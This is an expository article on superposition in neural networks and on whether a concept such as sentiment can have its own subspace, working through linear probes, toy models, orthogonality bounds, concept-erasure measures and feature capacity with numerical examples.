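# Superposition and whether a concept can have its own subspace in a neural network

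## Features, directions, probes and superposition

Superposition is a neural network's storage of features along overlapping directions from which a read-out can still recover their values. It allows a network to hold more features than it has dimensions. Several earlier papers had speculated about the idea before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks. Researchers commonly use probing to try to read one property of the input, such as the sentiment of a text, from a network's internal state. Work on probing often assumes that this state splits into one part that carries the property and another that carries everything else, an assumption that superposition puts in doubt.

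### Activation vectors, features and probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at a given position in the text is a list of d numbers, called the activation vector h, where d is in the thousands for large models. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, and "direction" has its ordinary geometric meaning in that space.

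A feature is a property of the input that the network's activations encode, such as how favourable a text is, whether it is about sport, or whether it is in the past tense. Usage varies. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word for the geometric structure inside the network that corresponds to such a property. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without firmly committing to any.

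Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry sentiment. She collects texts that people have labelled positive or negative, records h for each one, and fits a direction b and a constant c so that the score

b·h + c

comes out high for positive texts and low for negative ones. The inner product b·h multiplies the matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds up the results. This is a linear probe, and b is its probe direction. Sentiment is the concept, meaning the feature the probe should read. Topic and tense also vary from text to text and also leave their mark on h, which makes them nuisance features. If most of the positive texts in the sample happen to be about sport, the fitted b may respond to sport as well. Even a clean, accurate probe has a limited meaning. As Barez and colleagues stress, it establishes that the information is present in the activations,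 and leaves open whether the model uses it.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models. Removing that direction eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test set. But ordinary positive and negative texts also differ in topic and wording, so Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write 3,536 texts in matched pairs. Each pair described the same event with a good and a bad outcome, in the same tone or for the same audience. The average step from negative to positive pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience, in each of three model families (median cosine 0.953 to 0.975, where 1 means an identical direction). Within individual pairs,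 though, that shared direction accounted for only about 17 to 30% of the squared length of the step, and part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. A single direction therefore does not capture everything that changes in these models when a text turns from negative to positive.

A subspace is the set of all points reachable by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two that don't lie on the same line give a plane. Roughly, sentiment has its own subspace if changes in sentiment move h only within that subspace and changes in topic or tense move h only outside it. There are several ways to make this exact, and they are not equivalent.

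### The additive model

Most of the theory rests on a simple assumption about how features combine. Each feature i has a value f_i on a given input and a fixed representation direction a_i, and the activation vector is the sum

h = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + … + f_m a_m,

where m is the number of features that the layer stores. The sum is linear in the features only. A feature such as sentiment may itself be a very complicated function of the words.

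Applying a probe direction b_1 for feature 1 to this sum gives

b_1·h = f_1 (b_1·a_1) + the sum over all other features j of f_j (b_1·a_j).

The first term is the signal. The remaining sum is interference, the contribution of whichever nuisance features are active on that input.

Suppose that, in a two-dimensional space, sentiment has the direction (1, 0) and sport the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their inner product, or overlap, is 0.6. A probe that uses the sentiment direction will therefore give a reading of 0.6 on a neutral match report with a sport value of 1. The probe direction (1, −0.75) avoids this error because its inner product is 1 with the sentiment direction and 0 with the sport direction. So the best direction for reading a feature need not be the direction along which the network writes it. Now let past tense have the direction (0, 1). The new probe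 has an inner product of −0.75 with that direction, so past tense affects its reading. No sentiment probe can avoid interference from both sport and past tense, because in two dimensions only the zero vector is orthogonal to both of their directions.

How closely real networks follow the additive model is an open empirical question. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, in which some concepts do, because linear probes work for many concepts and adding a direction to the activations often changes a model's behaviour as expected. They also list counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

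### Fitting more directions than dimensions

If every feature had a direction orthogonal to all the others, each probe could use its own feature's direction and pick up no interference. But a d-dimensional space can contain at most d nonzero, mutually orthogonal directions. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives a proof. Suppose a_1 to a_m are such directions and some weighted sum of them, λ_1 a_1 + … + λ_m a_m, equals zero. Taking the inner product of that sum with a_j leaves only λ_j times the squared length of a_j, so λ_j must be zero for every j. The directions are therefore linearly independent, which means there can be at most d of them.

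The cap no longer applies if directions may overlap slightly. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that the number of pairwise almost orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) gives a proof using m random vectors. Each coordinate is set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss, so every vector has length 1. The overlap of any two vectors is a sum of d random terms of size 1/d, which are equally likely to be positive or negative and largely cancel. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than a tolerance ξ is at most 2·exp(−dξ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so as long as m² is smaller than exp(dξ²/2), the chance that any pair exceeds the tolerance is below 1. There must therefore be a set of m vectors in which every pair is within the tolerance.

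With d = 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.1, this argument guarantees about 28,000 directions, roughly seven times the dimension. At a tolerance of 0.2 it guarantees about 6 × 10^17, and at 0.05 only 13, far fewer than the 4,096 that exact orthogonality already allows. These are lower bounds, since a random construction may not be the best one, but they show how strongly "exponentially many" depends on the overlap allowed. The typical overlap of two random directions is about 1/√d according to *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025), or 0.016 here. That is much smaller than any of these tolerances, but the worst pair in a large collection sets the limit.

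These guarantees apply to pairs of feature directions, but a probe's output depends on the sum of all the features active at once. Small overlaps with thousands of active features could add up and swamp the signal. Whether this happens depends on k, the number of features active on one input, as well as on d and m.

### Sparsity and the 2022 toy model

A feature is sparse if its value is zero on most inputs. For example, most words in a corpus do not refer to Martin Luther King (an example from Elhage and colleagues), and most image patches do not contain a dog's head. Tense is a poor example of a sparse feature because nearly every sentence has one. When features are sparse, k is far smaller than m, and two features that share a dimension are rarely active at the same time.

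*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the network stores only the first feature and the read-out always reports the second as absent, the expected squared error is p. The network could instead store the features in opposite directions, h = f_1 − f_2, with a read-out that treats a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This fails only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p². Both readings are then wrong, so the expected error is 2p². For p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 when the features share the dimension and 0.05 when only one is stored. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and the relative improvement grows as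 the features become rarer.

The read-out in this example has to ignore values of the wrong sign, and a linear probe cannot do that. The best linear read-out of the same h explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements without anyone designing them. Their toy model takes m feature values, each zero with probability S and otherwise drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. It compresses them into d dimensions by the additive rule above and then tries to reconstruct them with

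estimate of f_i = ReLU(a_i·h + c_i).

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The model uses the same directions a_i to write and read features. Training adjusts these directions and the constants c_i to minimise the sum of the features' squared reconstruction errors, each multiplied by a number that Elhage and colleagues call the feature's importance.

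In their best-known experiment, five features of differing importance compete for two dimensions. What the trained model does with them depends on S.

| How often each feature is zero | What the trained model stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, on orthogonal directions of their own; it drops the other three |
| 80% of the time | Four features in two antipodal pairs, each pair pointing opposite ways along one line; it drops the fifth |
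| 90% of the time | All five, as the corners of a pentagon |

Antipodal pairs work as in the two-feature case. If one member of a pair is active with value 0.8, the reading along its own direction is 0.8 and the reading along its partner's is −0.8, which the ReLU turns into a correct zero. If the partner is also active, with value 0.5, the two partly cancel, and the model outputs 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31, so even a single active feature produces a false positive reading on both of its neighbours, which the ReLU lets through. Training makes the constants c_i slightly negative, which pushes small false readings below zero, and changes the lengths of the vectors to make up for what the constants subtract from the true signal.

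Superposition in this model depends on the ReLU. A purely linear version keeps only the d most important features at every level of sparsity, because interference would increase the loss more than representing an extra feature would reduce it. The same broad pattern appeared with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 in 20. The features also need not be evenly spaced. When the experimenters made one feature in the pentagon active more often than the others, the others moved away from it.

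These are tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far the results generalise. The basic experiments also make the features independent of one another, which words in real text are not. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained similar models on records of which words occur together in passages of text, and found that interference sometimes helped. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, so overlap between their directions let the presence of one word help reconstruct the other. The toy model shows that training can produce superposition and why sparsity favours it, but not how much superposition a large language model contains.

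### Superposition and mixed neurons

Superposition was originally proposed partly because many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic, but they can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features in two dimensions. If the first lies along (1, 0) and the second along (0, 1), each neuron, that is, each coordinate, responds to only one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both features. The two directions are still orthogonal, so a probe along either one reads its feature perfectly, with no interference from the other. Rotating the directions back makes each neuron respond to only one feature again.

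Whether neurons mix features therefore depends on the choice of axes, but rotation doesn't change the overlap between directions. This is why Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions: each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature, and a single decoder can recover all the features' values to within a stated tolerance. The rotated pair doesn't meet the first condition. Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has at least as many neurons as features, as in 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues that Barez and colleagues cite. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis.

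The rotated pair also shows that a concept can be spread over every neuron and still be separate from the other concept. In the pentagon, by contrast, each of the five directions overlaps with the other four. A language model that stores many more features than it has dimensions cannot make them all orthogonal, but this does not determine whether a particular feature, such as sentiment, can have part of the space to itself.

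## What it means for a concept to have its own subspace

The claim that a concept such as sentiment has its own subspace can mean at least five things. Each compares the concept's representation direction, a_c, with the directions a_j of all the nuisance features in the same layer. The table lists the conditions for a concept with a single direction under the additive model, from most to least demanding. Each condition implies those below it.

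| Kind of separation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Coordinate blocks | a_c is zero outside one set of coordinates, and every a_j is zero inside that set |
| Orthogonal subspaces | a_c·a_j = 0 for every j |
| Independent subspaces | a_c is not a weighted sum of the a_j |
| Exact probe | Some b has b·a_c = 1 and b·a_j = 0 for every j |
| Probe within a tolerance | Some b keeps b·h within ε of f_c on every input in a stated set |

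Some concepts need more than one direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which spans a plane. Every direction of such a concept must meet the block or orthogonality condition. Independence then means the concept's subspace shares only the zero vector with the nuisance span, which is the set of all weighted sums of the nuisance directions.

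### Blocks, right angles and independence

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, assume that a concept and the main task occupy separate blocks of coordinates. They consider a text classifier with a main task, such as predicting a person's profession, and a concept that someone wants to remove from its activations, such as gender. In their Assumption 3.1, the activation vector is z = [z_m, z_p], where the coordinates in z_p carry the concept and those in z_m carry the main task. For a probe meant to read gender, z_m is the nuisance part. A coordinate belongs to z_p if changing the concept, and therefore the text, changes its value.

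Kumar and colleagues chose this structure as the easiest possible setting for a probe, and do not claim that trained networks have it. They proved that a probe can use z_m even in this setting if the concept and the main task are correlated. They also had to assume that a linear function of z_p predicts the concept perfectly, because the blocks alone don't ensure this. For example, if z_p were a point on a circle, with one class at the top and bottom and the other at the left and right, no linear probe could separate the classes. The additive model rules out such cases because a feature's value only scales a fixed direction.

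The two features in the earlier example are orthogonal, but they lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, so they don't form coordinate blocks. A suitable rotation always turns orthogonal subspaces into coordinate blocks.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, define a concept subspace of this orthogonal kind, with a tolerance. They split the activation space into a subspace for the concept and its orthogonal complement, which contains every vector at right angles to it. Their yardstick is information: how far knowing one part of the vector reduces uncertainty about the model's next word, or about the concept's value in that word (singular or plural, for example). Four conditions must hold to within a small ε:

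- Erasure: the complement holds no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: the concept subspace holds all of it.
- Containment: for anyone who already knows the concept's value, the concept subspace reveals nothing more about the next word.
- Stability: the complement keeps everything else that the full vector reveals about the next word.

Guerner and colleagues calculate all four from the language model's next-word probabilities, without training a probe. Their tolerance is therefore an amount of information, whereas the tolerance in the last row of the table is a probe's error.

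A concept's subspace can be independent of the nuisance span without being orthogonal to it. If the two share only the zero vector, any sum of a concept part and a nuisance part splits back into those parts in exactly one way. An oblique projection finds the concept part by moving h parallel to the nuisance span until it reaches the concept's subspace. An orthogonal projection instead moves h at right angles to the concept's subspace, and it gives the same result for every h only if the two subspaces are orthogonal.

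The best-known formal definition of a disentangled representation belongs at this level. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from changes in the world. Their example is a grid containing one object, which can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour, and which reappears at the opposite edge when it leaves the grid. The changes of each type form a group in the mathematical sense: one change followed by another gives a change of the same type, and every change has a reverse. Higgins and colleagues call a representation disentangled, relative to a chosen division of the changes into groups, if

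1. every change in the world corresponds to a definite change in the representation, and
2. the representation space splits into subspaces, each of which only one group of changes affects.

They construct such a representation for the grid. With N columns, column x becomes the point at an angle of 360x/N degrees on a circle, and vertical position and colour each have their own circle. The three circles take six dimensions in total. Moving one step to the right rotates the first circle by 360/N degrees and leaves the other four coordinates unchanged.

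Higgins and colleagues do not require subspaces to align with the neurons or be at right angles to each other, and they allow a subspace to have several dimensions, so their definition divides the space into independent subspaces. It is stricter than the table's condition in two ways. First, every factor must be separate from every other, whereas the table only separates one concept from the rest. Second, each change must act on the representation in a consistent way. This rules out some divisions that look natural. For example, rotations about the three axes cannot each have a subspace, because turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. Rotation as a whole can still have a subspace separate from colour.

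### Representation directions and probe directions

A concept with one direction has an independent subspace exactly when it has an exact probe. Suppose an exact probe b exists but a_c is a weighted sum of the nuisance directions a_j. Then b·a_c would be the same weighted sum of the b·a_j, which are all zero. But b·a_c is 1, so a_c must lie outside the nuisance span.

For the converse, suppose that a_c lies outside the nuisance span. Subtract from a_c its orthogonal projection onto that span. This leaves a nonzero remainder r at right angles to every a_j. Now set

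b = r / |r|².

Then b·a_j = 0 for every nuisance feature, and b·a_c = 1 because a_c − r is orthogonal to r. The corresponding oblique projection maps h to (b·h) a_c, so it measures the value with the probe direction b and places the result along the representation direction a_c.

A concept with several directions needs an exact probe for each of them. A single exact probe would show only that one part of the concept is readable, and another part might still lie in the nuisance span.

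Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of direction with two features of a text, whether it is about a cat and whether it is happy. The directions used earlier for sentiment and sport will serve as numbers:

a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8).

The orthogonal projection of a_cat onto the line through a_happy is (0.36, 0.48). Subtracting this from a_cat leaves r = (0.64, −0.48), which has squared length 0.64. Dividing r by its squared length gives the probe b_cat = (1, −0.75), and the same steps for the other feature give the probe b_happy = (0, 1.25). Each probe has an inner product of 1 with its own feature's representation direction and 0 with the other's.

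A text with a cat value of 1 and a happiness value of 0.5 has the activation vector (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4). The cat probe gives 1.3 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 1, and the happiness probe gives 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. Both values are exactly right, even though the representation directions have a dot product of 0.6. Using the representation directions as probes would give 1.3 for cat and 1.1 for happiness.

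No pair of orthogonal lines separates these two features. The cat feature has no component only along the line perpendicular to a_cat. The other line in the pair must then be a_cat's own, and the happiness feature has a component of size 0.6 along it.

Garg and colleagues also construct a much more extreme case. Take unit vectors c_1 to c_m and two more, u and v, all at right angles to one another, and set

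a_i = c_i + 3u and b_i = c_i + 3v.

Multiplying out gives b_i·a_i = 1 and b_i·a_j = 0, so every probe is exact. Yet any two representation directions have a cosine of 0.9, and a feature's representation direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe direction. In the paper's version, c_1 to c_m, u and v are only nearly orthogonal, which allows m to exceed d but introduces small errors. Large overlaps between representation directions therefore do not by themselves prevent accurate linear reading, which depends on the inner product of each probe direction with the other features' representation directions.

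The vectors in this construction are about 3.2 units long. Garg and colleagues prove that the odd geometry disappears if all representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1 and the reading errors are small. Each feature's representation and probe vectors then point in nearly the same direction, and different features have nearly orthogonal directions. Longer probe vectors also make readings more sensitive to disturbances in the activations, since a disturbance can shift a probe's reading by up to the disturbance's size times the length of b.

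### What depends on the choice of coordinates

Independent subspaces stay independent under an invertible linear change of coordinates, even one that doesn't preserve right angles. In the cat example, the linear map from h to (b_cat·h, b_happy·h) is invertible and sends the two representation directions to (1, 0) and (0, 1). So independent subspaces become separate blocks of coordinates when the axes are suitably stretched and slanted. For orthogonal subspaces, a rotation is enough.

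Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain how an invertible linear map A affects representation and probe directions. If an activation vector h becomes Ah, a representation direction a becomes Aa, while a probe direction b must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to keep giving the same readings. The product b·a stays the same, but the overlap between two representation directions generally changes. Whether two concepts are orthogonal therefore depends on the choice of inner product, unlike whether one of them has an exact probe.

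This has practical consequences for attention, the mechanism in a language model that moves information between positions in a text. Attention compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by their inner products. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix, and all the keys by its inverse transpose, changes none of the model's outputs but can change the angle between two query directions to almost any value. Yao and colleagues conclude that such angles are not properties of the model. The same transformation doesn't change the activation vectors between layers, so it gives no reason to reject claims about angles there.

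One response is to choose the inner product deliberately. Lee and colleagues describe a "causal inner product", defined by Park and colleagues, that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently. The theory covers only a model's last layer. Lee and colleagues also note that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces, and that whitening (rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction) can make random vectors nearly orthogonal too. So near-orthogonality is weak evidence that a network has set a subspace aside for a concept.

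### Reading within a tolerance

If the nuisance directions span the whole space, no exact probe exists. The weakest condition in the table may still hold. In the definition that Garg and colleagues use, a probe b recovers a feature within ε on a set S of inputs if

|b·h − f_c| < ε for every input in S.

This is called linear accessibility. Garg and colleagues usually take S to be the set of inputs with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1.

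In the earlier example with sentiment along (1, 0), sport along (0.6, 0.8) and past tense along (0, 1), sentiment has no exact probe. Suppose feature values run from 0 to 1 and the probe is b = (0.75, −0.25). When only one feature is active, with value 1, the probe gives 0.75 for sentiment, 0.25 for sport and −0.25 for past tense, while the correct readings are 1, 0 and 0. The error is never more than 0.25 on inputs with one active feature, and no other linear probe has a smaller maximum error on these inputs.

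However, on a past-tense text with a sentiment value of 1, the same probe gives 0.5, an error of 0.5. So whether sentiment counts as accessible depends on S as well as ε. Sentiment is roughly readable here, but it has no subspace of its own in any stricter sense, because its direction lies entirely inside the nuisance span.

### Correlated labels and selective changes

None of the five conditions depends on how often features occur together in the data. Guerner and colleagues give an example in which two features have separate axes but are perfectly correlated. One axis of a two-dimensional space represents whether a verb is singular or plural, and the other represents which verb it is. In their imaginary corpus, 70% of the verbs are "goes" and 30% are "walk". Deleting the singular–plural axis removes exactly what it should. But the identity of the verb still determines its number, so the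 remaining axis holds 0.88 bits of information about number, the entire uncertainty of a 70/30 split. Removing that information would require deleting the second axis as well.

To avoid this problem, Guerner and colleagues test a subspace on artificial vectors that combine the concept part of one text's vector with the remaining part of another's, drawn independently. Conversely, cats and happiness could be statistically independent in a corpus even though their representation directions overlap by 0.6.

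Being able to change one concept without changing another is a further property, and it matters whether the change is to the text or to the activations. Kumar et al. and Higgins et al. define their subspaces by changes to the input or to the world that produces it. Researchers who steer a model instead add a vector to its activations. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the ideal "causal selectivity", which means that adding any positive multiple of an attribute's vector leaves the probability of every causally separable attribute unchanged. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) defines two concepts as causally separable if every combination of their values is well defined.

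Exact probes provide part of this. Adding a_cat to the activations raises the cat probe's reading by 1 and doesn't change the happiness probe's reading. Adding b_cat would lower the happiness reading by 0.94, so the ideal direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it. How a change affects the model's behavior depends on its later layers. If one of them responds to happiness along a_happy and not along b_happy, adding a_cat changes that layer's input by 0.6. Guerner and colleagues used a one-dimensional subspace to control whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs, but the same approach did not work for grammatical gender in French.

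### Four measurable counterparts

Researchers usually cannot check the conditions in the table directly, because they do not know the directions of most nuisance features. But they can estimate a subspace for one concept and test what classifiers can read inside and outside it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define four measures based on such tests. They use separate data for each of three steps: estimating the subspace, training the classifiers and testing them.

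| Measure | What the classifier predicts, and from where | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The concept, inside its subspace (accuracy) | As accurate as on the full activations | No better than guessing the commonest class |
| Leakage | The concept, after removal of its subspace (accuracy) | No better than guessing the commonest class | As accurate as on the full activations |
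| Purity | Another concept, inside the subspace (error rate) | As many errors as guessing the commonest class | As few errors as on the full activations |
| Erasure damage | Another concept, after removal of the subspace (error rate) | As few errors as on the full activations | As many errors as guessing the commonest class |

Naowarat and colleagues call the last measure "interference". The four measures correspond loosely to Guerner and colleagues' conditions: high retention corresponds to encapsulation, low leakage to erasure, high purity to containment, and low erasure damage to stability.

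A leakage score depends on the classifier and the data. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used method for removing a concept so that no linear classifier can recover it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this goal is met exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every class. The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the method, and a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept. Purity and erasure damage also need not be symmetric between two concepts. Naowarat and colleagues tested the language model BERT on short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. The one-dimensional gender subspace revealed little about profession, but the larger profession subspace partly revealed gender.

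High retention alone does not single out one subspace. The full activation space has perfect retention by definition, and so does any subspace that contains a good one. Fixing the dimension at one does not settle the matter. A projection onto the line through a vector s has the form

h → (b·h) s, with b·s = 1.

A classifier trained on that line receives only the number b·h, so retention depends on b, not s. If b is an exact probe for the concept, every s with b·s = 1 gives perfect retention. Leakage does depend on s, because removing the projection from h leaves f_c (a_c − s) of the concept behind, which vanishes only if s = a_c. Three ways of splitting the space in the cat example show the difference.

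| Projection | What the cat subspace carries | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, onto a_cat | f_cat + 0.6 f_happy | f_happy |
| Orthogonal, onto b_cat | f_cat | f_happy + 0.6 f_cat |
| Oblique, onto a_cat along a_happy | f_cat | f_happy |

The entries are correct up to a scale factor. If the two features vary independently, the orthogonal projection onto a_cat has no leakage but imperfect retention and purity. Projecting onto b_cat gives perfect retention and purity but causes leakage and erasure damage. Only the oblique projection does well on all four measures, and the LEACE formula produces the same projection in this example. "LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" points out that zero leakage constrains only which directions the removal step deletes, so where the remainder lands can be chosen to change the activations as little as possible.

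Several subspaces can also have high retention because of redundancy. Suppose a network with three neurons represents the concept along (1, 0, 1) and the only nuisance feature along (0, 1, 0). The first and third neurons each give the concept exactly, so the axis of each is a one-dimensional subspace with perfect retention. Removing either axis leaves the concept fully readable from the other.

In the BERT experiment, Naowarat and colleagues compared the LEACE subspace with one spanned by the weights of an ordinary linear classifier. Both had the best possible retention for gender and for profession, but the classifier's subspace left substantial information about the concept outside it, while the LEACE subspace left almost none. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the activations, although the cat example shows that orthogonal projection onto a probe direction can produce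 the same pattern without redundancy. Whatever the cause, a finding about the geometry of one subspace, such as its angle to another concept's subspace, may not hold for a different subspace that retains the concept equally well.

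## The argument from having more features than dimensions

The idea that a concept has its own subspace is older than the work on superposition. Guerner and colleagues trace it to a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues and call it the linear subspace hypothesis: some linear subspace of the activation space contains all the information about the concept. Superposition seems to rule out an exact version of this by counting alone. The argument has four premises:

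1. Features add linearly, so h = f_1 a_1 + … + f_m a_m.
2. The layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so m > d.
3. The concept's direction a_c is a weighted sum of the nuisance directions.
4. Nuisance values vary freely, so any nuisance feature can change while all the other features keep their values.

The conclusion is that no linear map keeps the concept and cancels every nuisance feature. The proof does not use premise 2, which matters only as a reason to believe premise 3.

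Suppose that some probe, b·h plus a constant, gives f_c exactly on every input. If two inputs differ only in nuisance feature j, the concept has the same value on both, so the probe's two readings must be equal. But the readings differ by the change in f_j times b·a_j, so b·a_j must be zero. The same is true for every other nuisance feature. If a_c is a weighted sum of the nuisance directions, then b·a_c is also zero, as shown earlier, and the probe doesn't respond to the concept.

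If the nuisance directions span the whole space, b is a weighted sum of them. Then b·b = 0, so b is the zero vector. The argument also covers maps that return a vector instead of a number, such as projections. A linear map that sends every a_j to zero also sends every weighted sum of them to zero, including a_c.

A third direction in a plane is enough to cause the problem, as past tense did in the earlier example with sentiment and sport. Shi and colleagues analyse another case, with three directions 120 degrees apart: a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and a_3 = (−0.5, −0.87). Any two span the plane, so none of the three features has an exact probe.

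The three directions also sum to zero, so h is zero both when all three features are active with equal values and when none is active. No read-out, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish these two inputs. But if the values are never negative and at most one feature is active at a time, a ReLU read-out recovers all three exactly. The four premises rule out only exact linear reading, not nonlinear reading or reading within a tolerance. Garg and colleagues show that reading within a tolerance is possible for exponentially many features when few are active at once.

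### Features with a dimension to themselves

When a network has more features than dimensions, at least one pair of feature directions must overlap, but as Shi and colleagues point out, not every feature has to overlap another. Some concepts' directions may therefore lie outside the nuisance span.

Consider five features in three dimensions:

a_1 = (1, 0, 0), a_2 = (0, 1, 0), a_3 = (0, −1, 0), a_4 = (0, 0, 1), a_5 = (0, 0, −1).

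Here m exceeds d, but the first feature still has its own axis, so the probe (1, 0, 0) reads it exactly, whatever the values of the other four. Those four form two antipodal pairs, and none of them has an exact probe because each direction is the negative of its partner's.

When m exceeds d, between 0 and d − 1 of the features can have exact probes. Each feature with an exact probe needs one dimension that the other features do not span, and the features without exact probes need at least one dimension between them. A layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features could therefore have exact probes for 4,095 of them, but all the rest would then have to lie on a single line.

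At the other extreme, if a network's directions were random, any d of them would span the space with probability 1, and no feature would have an exact probe. Exact separation is also fragile. If a_2 in the five-feature example changes to (0.01, 1, 0), then a_2 + a_3 = (0.01, 0, 0), so the first feature's direction lies in the nuisance span and the feature no longer has an exact probe. But the old probe is off by only 0.01 times the value of feature 2. A concept can therefore fail the exact test even when interference barely affects its reading, so the size of the error matters more than the failure.

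Trained toy models sometimes give features dimensions of their own. When Elhage and colleagues stored 20 features in 5 dimensions and gradually made the features sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions while the most important ones initially kept their own. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived a threshold for a different toy model. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of m independent inputs, using only d neurons that each square a weighted sum of the inputs. An input's weight in the target is its importance. Suppose one input has importance V and all the others have importance 1. The first then gets its own dimension, however sparse the inputs are, whenever

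V ≥ (m − 1)/(d − 1).

With six features and three dimensions, an importance of 2.5 is enough. When m and d are both large, the threshold is roughly m/d.

Scherlis and colleagues also trained the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, with six features in three dimensions, and found that a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. Importance makes a dedicated dimension more likely in some networks but does not guarantee one.

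### Capacity and orthogonal groups

Scherlis and colleagues measure the share of a dimension that feature i receives by its capacity,

C_i = (a_i·a_i)² / the sum over all features j of (a_i·a_j)².

The sum includes j = i. Capacity is 1 if a_i is at right angles to every other direction, and it falls as overlaps grow. A feature that the layer does not store has capacity 0. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity "dimensionality". The capacities add up to at most d, however many features there are.

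The proof treats each feature i's inner products with all m features as a vector in m-dimensional space. C_i is the squared cosine of the angle between this vector and the i-th axis. The vector depends linearly on a_i, which has only d coordinates, so the vectors for all the features lie in a single subspace of at most d dimensions. Among the vectors in that subspace, the projection of the i-th axis's unit vector makes the smallest angle with the axis, so C_i is at most the squared length of that projection. Over all m axes, these squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the C_i add up to at most d.

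The bound limits the total without fixing how the features divide it, as three arrangements of five features show.

| Arrangement | d | Capacities | Features with an exact probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature on its own axis and two antipodal pairs | 3 | 1 for the single feature, 1/2 for each of the others | 1 |
| A triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair at right angles to it | 3 | 2/3 for each corner, 1/2 for each member of the pair | 0 |
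| A pentagon | 2 | 2/5 each | 0 |

In every row the capacities add up to d. Scherlis and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the directions fall into groups that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces and, within each group, spread evenly over the group's subspace. Features then interfere only with others in their own group. Elhage and colleagues found many small groups of this kind when they trained a model with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions.

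Features in different groups can therefore be separated even when features within a group cannot. In the second row of the table, projecting onto the triangle's plane removes the antipodal pair's contribution, but a probe for one corner of the triangle still picks up interference from the other two. A concept therefore has its own orthogonal subspace if it corresponds to the whole triangle, but not if it corresponds to a single corner.

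Which features share a group depends on the data. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models tended to put features that occur together in different groups and features that never occur together in the same group, ideally pointing in opposite directions. If language models did the same, a group might hold alternatives, such as the languages a text can be written in. A probe could then separate the group as a whole from topic or tone, but it could not exactly separate the languages from one another.

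There is little reason yet to expect many small groups in a language model. A single group that fills the whole space also reaches the bound, and in the squaring network of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions form one large group. Elhage and colleagues say the geometric structures they found seem "too elegant to be true" and are probably due partly to their particular toy model.

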